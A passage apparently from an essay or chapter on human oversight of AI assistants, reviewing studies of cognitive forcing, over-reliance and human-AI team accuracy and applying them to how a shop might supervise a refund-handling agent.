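*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 people online. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and gave the carbohydrate saving and similarity in flavour for each. In the three forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, answer before they saw it, or wait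 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion immediately or worked without AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with cognitive forcing and 64% without it (p = 0.003). They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with forcing and 8% without. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong picks.

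Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing made people roughly five percentage points less accurate when the AI was right.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence for this is mixed. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, but their average trust and wish to use the system again were not significantly lower. The trade-off appears mainly in correlations, in which people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. That could also happen if trusting people are easier to mislead whatever the design.

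The benefits may also differ between people. On questions the AI got wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy hard thinking, and only from 3% to 6% among the others, a rise that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the right ingredient.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. AI recommendations biased their judgements, and three forcing designs failed to reduce that bias.

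*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing with a language model. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts by GPT-4o for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in one step of its plan, a second had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, a third answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

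People missed the fewest errors with the question about assumptions and the most with the what-if question, although they rated the what-if question as more helpful. The difference between these two questions was the only significant one in over-reliance (p = 0.008), so the result doesn't show that either question works better than none. Participants also answered the questions after reading the draft and judging how ready it was, which may be too late to change a first impression.

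GPT-4o is far less capable than current models, but that matters little for this result because the researchers chose the errors. Current models' own errors may be harder to spot than a missing step.

### Parts that the user puts together

Students in the note-taking experiment learned most from short summaries, which they had to work into their own notes. Having people assemble the parts themselves can have the same effect as cognitive forcing without a separate interruption, since they can't easily combine pieces they haven't read. This approach suits people who want to learn the task or feel that the result is theirs.

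Evidence from writing is suggestive but weak. In *Beyond chat*, Ocampo, Bown and Grace had 23 museum visitors write a very short science-fiction story with AI. Twelve could only chat with the AI, while 11 also had a text editor that they and the AI could both write in. People with the editor were more likely to say the story contained their own words, and those with only chat were more likely to say the AI had done most of the work. None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant. One person in the chat-only group felt as if they were cheating, even though all the ideas were theirs.

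Errors can also be harder to find in partial help than in a complete solution. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people relied on wrong answers least when they saw the AI's complete solution, more when they saw part of it, and most when they saw no explanation. A complete solution may expose the step where the AI went wrong, as the highlighted path did in the maze experiments.

The other drawback is time. The suggested sentences for politicians' emails saved almost none, while full drafts nearly halved the time. A trainee at the refund desk may benefit from putting a letter together from parts, but an experienced worker with a long queue probably won't.

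### Adaptive automation

No fixed degree of automation suits every case. A new worker needs practice that an experienced one doesn't, and a shop can absorb a mistaken refund for a kettle more easily than one for a whole kitchen. Human factors researchers usually call automation adaptive if the system itself changes how much it does, for instance by taking over a task when the operator is overloaded, and often call it adaptable if the user changes the setting. A shop can also set a rule in advance, such as letting the agent pay refunds below £50 and ask about the rest.

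There is some evidence that the best kind of help depends on the situation. In *Timing Matters* (2025), people who came up with ideas before using a language model had ideas less similar to the model's and were more confident in their creativity. But thinking first takes time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports that having a language model from the start helped people write an essay when time was short. When they had longer, starting alone and getting the model later worked best, and having it from the start tended to make their essays worse.

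A designer could also divide the job, giving each part to the person or the AI, whichever does it better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found only three that fixed such a division in advance. On average, the teams in those three experiments outperformed the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better, by 0.22 standard deviations, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87.

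The main difficulty is telling the cases apart. The rules that Shi and colleagues tested for choosing between human and AI answers didn't help on average. At the refund desk, a £40 claim might look routine until someone notices that the kettle gave the customer an electric shock.

A system that keeps changing how much it does can also confuse people. A worker who isn't sure whether the agent is handling a refund may assume it is. Fixed rules visible to the worker avoid this, although they are cruder. If workers choose their own settings, some will choose whatever interrupts them least, like the Codex users who switched to a mode with no restrictions.

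### Full automation with selective checks

If an assistant is better at the job than the person reviewing its work, the review can make the results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments dated January 2020 to June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

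The average conceals a large difference. When the AI was better than people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. When people were better, it did 0.46 better than people alone. One research team found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

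Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

The results also depended on the type of task. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 standard deviations on decisions between fixed options. They gained 0.19 when people had to create something, such as a text or an image, although that gain could be due to chance. Handling a refund involves both kinds of task, so a worker using AI might write a better letter but make a worse decision.

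These experiments support only part of the case for selective checks. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The results therefore show that having a person decide every case can be a mistake, but they provide little evidence about having a person check only a few. The systems tested were also mostly older ones. AI now does better than people at many more tasks, so combinations of a person and an AI that do worse than the AI alone are probably more common than they were in 2023.

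Better models strengthen the case further. Suppose that a worker who reviews every letter corrects half of the wrong ones and spoils 2% of the right ones. If 10% of 1,000 letters are wrong, the worker corrects 50 and spoils 18. If 1% are wrong, the worker corrects five and spoils about 20. With e as the share of wrong letters, reviewing them all reduces the number of errors only when

0.5 × e > 0.02 × (1 − e),

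which is true when e is above about 3.8%.

When some errors are far more serious than others, their severity matters as well as their number. If each error the worker corrects would have done ten times as much harm as each one the worker introduces, the threshold drops to about 0.4%. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about medical diagnosis and bail decisions, where it may be worth involving people even if they lower average accuracy, as long as they prevent rare disasters.

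### The automation conundrum

It is doubtful that people can prevent rare disasters. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) restates what she calls the automation conundrum, which is that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its supervisors are to be "aware of critical information and able to take over manual control" when they need to. The conundrum covers reliability as well as how much the machine does, whereas the routine-failure trade-off concerns only the latter. Making an agent more reliable could therefore leave its supervisor less prepared, even if the agent's job stays the same.

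If a worker who hardly ever sees a mistake corrects only a fifth of the wrong letters, the threshold in the first calculation rises from 3.8% to about 9%, which strengthens the case for full automation over reviewing every letter. But that worker is also unlikely to catch the rare, costly mistake that was the best reason for keeping a reviewer.

Endsley thinks people often can't tell when they have lost track of the situation, so they don't know when to pay more attention. She cites her review of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness bore little relation to what they knew. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% thought Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency.

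Showing people what the automation is doing, and why, may help. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments and found that this kind of transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding workload, both for people who judged an agent's proposals and for people who supervised agents. The results varied, and about half of the studies were military. An agent at a support desk may also produce a record much too long to fit on an operator's display.

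Selective checks avoid part of the conundrum because nobody has to watch continuously. The shop can pick letters at random and give a worker enough time to compare each one with the order and the rules. If the worker finds no errors in 300 letters, and would have caught any that were there, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all letters are wrong. If the worker catches only half of the errors, the limit is about 2%, so the shop should plant some errors to measure how many the worker catches.

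A random sample measures the error rate but will probably miss a single disastrous refund, so the shop also needs to check high-stakes cases before the agent acts. Full automation is best when the assistant decides better than the available reviewers, mistakes do little harm or are easy to undo, and someone measures how often they happen.

### A routine refund and a disputed one

The leaking kettle is a routine case because it cost £40 and the 60-day rule plainly applies. Suppose instead that a café wants £4,000 back for a leaking coffee machine it bought 50 days ago. The café blames a fault, but the shop's repairer thinks the café damaged the machine by never removing the limescale. The refund rules don't cover how to resolve that disagreement.

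| Option | Kettle, £40 | Coffee machine, £4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis only | The worker spends time on an obvious decision | The assistant collects the messages, photographs and repair report, and the worker weighs them |
| Parts to assemble | Good practice for a trainee, slow for anyone else | Helps the worker write a letter they can explain and defend |
| Adaptive automation | The agent goes ahead | The amount and the dispute send the case to a worker |
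| Full automation with selective checks | The agent pays, and a worker reads a sample of cases | A check after payment may come too late |

For the kettle, full automation with selective checks is the best choice if tests have shown that the agent rarely gets such cases wrong. The shop could improve on it with a simple form of adaptive automation that everyone can understand, in which the agent pays refunds on its own but a worker checks each refusal before it goes out. Refusals need the check because wrongly refusing may lose the customer, while wrongly paying for a kettle costs £40.

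The worker should make the choice about the coffee machine. The experiments that favour AI alone had known right answers, but here the shop may never find out who was right, so it can't measure how well the agent judges such disputes. The assistant can gather the evidence without giving a verdict. The worker can then write down a provisional decision and ask the assistant to criticise it, just as the journalists wanted criticism of their pitches. Deciding first might take an extra ten minutes, which is little when £4,000 is at stake.

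This arrangement leaves workers with refusals and disputes, and new staff might never handle an ordinary refund. Bainbridge advises regular manual work, so the shop could give every worker a few randomly chosen routine cases and hide the agent's answer until the worker has decided. The worker would get practice, and the shop could investigate every case where the worker and the agent disagreed.
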